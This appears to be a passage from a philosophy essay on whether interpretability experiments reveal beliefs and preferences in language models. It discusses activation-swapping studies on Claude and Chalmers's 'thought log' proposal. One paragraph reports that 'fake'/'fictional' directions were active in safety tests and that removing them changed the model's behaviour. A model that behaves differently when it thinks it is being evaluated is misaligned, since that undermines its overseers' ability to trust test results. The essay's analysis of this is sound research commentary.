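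These results are among the best so far, and they count against the idea that the probes detect truth itself, since the invented facts were false. An invented fact is also less secure if it conflicts with everything else the model has learnt. We would expect this of a belief, but it is not easily explained if the probes only detect what the training texts repeat. The results therefore go some way towards meeting the criteria of coherence and use. They do not settle what makes the state about bats, and a theorist who explains content through causes, functions or roles would still have to explain that.

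### States that a model can put into words

Until recently, researchers mostly looked for one property at a time. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a way to connect a model's activations with every token in its vocabulary. For each layer they calculated

J = the average of ∂(final vector) / ∂(activations at that layer)

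J measures how a tiny change at a given layer would change the vector from which the model computes its next token, at the same position or a later one. It is averaged over a thousand texts so that it reflects what the activations generally do. J yields a direction for each word, and this direction disposes the model to produce that word if the occasion arises.

The researchers used these directions to read and change the activations, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8". The word "spider" does not appear in the prompt or the answer, but its direction was strongly active in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed to "6". They then tried random swaps on 50 prompts with a similar unstated step. The answer changed as it should in 70 per cent of cases for Sonnet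 and for a larger model, and in 54 per cent for a smaller one.

Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly, to check whether the direction for "ant" just contains a bit of "6". Swapping the animals had its effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the answer. In another test, the single swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In a wider test, however, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. Most of the failures occurred when the original word's direction was already weak before the swap.

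These results lend support to conceptual role theories because they show that one state combines with others to produce a range of appropriate conclusions, and that changing the state changes the conclusions. The state also seems to do more than prepare the model to write a particular word. When the model answered a question in Chinese about the opposite of "small", the direction for the English word "big" was active. Replacing it with the direction for "long" made the model answer with the Chinese word for "long". But these results don't settle whether the "ant" state is about ants or about how people use words for them, since either would lead to the answer "6".

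Gurnee and colleagues also found that a model can use information it is not in a position to report. They gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Similarly, the model could break lines of text at the right length while no direction for a number was active. Such a direction appeared only when they asked it how long a line was.

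So the state that controls what a model reports may differ from the state that controls what it does. If the first is set to French and the second to Spanish, it is hard to say which language the model represents the passage as being in. Harding could say that the answer depends on the task. Someone who thinks beliefs guide both speech and action would probably say that the model has no single belief about the language.

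Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only concepts that a single token can express, and that some of its results make no sense to them. They work for Anthropic, which makes the models. Anthropic's own summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares these states to the few events in a person's brain that she can describe and control. The comparison concerns what the states do, and the paper takes no position on whether a model experiences anything.

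### From concepts to beliefs and preferences

The philosopher David Chalmers set a more ambitious goal in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He proposed that researchers try to build a "thought log", a running record of a system's propositional attitudes. While a chatbot was helping someone to travel, for example, the log might contain these entries:

- Belief: the train leaves at noon.
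- Goal: the user catches the train.

Chalmers allows that a model may have only something similar to beliefs and goals. Even so, each entry in a log of these states needs a whole proposition and an attitude towards it, and he thinks existing methods mostly find concepts. To get from activations to propositions, he looks to philosophical theories that explain content through causes, roles and interpretation.

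The work of Gurnee and colleagues makes progress toward this goal but remains far from it. Their method might show that "dog", "cat" and "chase" are active, but not which animal is chasing the other. It also doesn't identify the attitude, such as belief or desire. When they told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the direction for "orange" became active, but the model need not have believed anything about oranges or wanted one.

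Researchers can still make many useful claims without reducing content to something else. They can say that certain activations carry information about a property, that the model uses this information in certain tasks, and that changing it has certain effects. They can also prefer one description of a state's content to another if it better predicts the effects of new interventions, as "mine or yours" does. But if two descriptions make the same predictions, as with "mine" and "can form one end of a line", researchers should not claim to have found which one is correct.

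Reports of a model's beliefs usually claim more than the experiments show. In some safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues found that directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active, and that removing them could make the model behave worse. This is evidence that a state connected with fakeness affected the model's behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the model believed it was being tested. To attribute that belief, researchers would want to show that the state concerned this particular situation rather than fiction in general, fitted with the model's other states, and had similar effects in other tests.

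Claims that a model has preferences need at least as much evidence. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model that its last choice had made it happy or sad, and asked it to decide whether to repeat the choice. When they swapped the model's internal directions for words like "repeat" and "switch", its decision reversed. The experiment identifies a state that controls a choice, but it does not show that the model preferred anything, because the prompt had supplied the supposed feeling. If the model had a preference of its own, the preference would have to guide its choices across many tasks and wordings without such instructions.

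Asking a model about its internal states is not a reliable substitute for experiments. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recommend separating what a system observably does from claims about the capacities behind it. They note that even the verb "says" in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" encourages readers to imagine an intentional speaker. If a chatbot writes that it prefers poetry to spreadsheets, a researcher can report that it wrote this. She could then test which task it chooses when it has the option, and whether changing the state behind the statement also changes the choice. The Spanish passages give reason to expect that sometimes the choice will not change.
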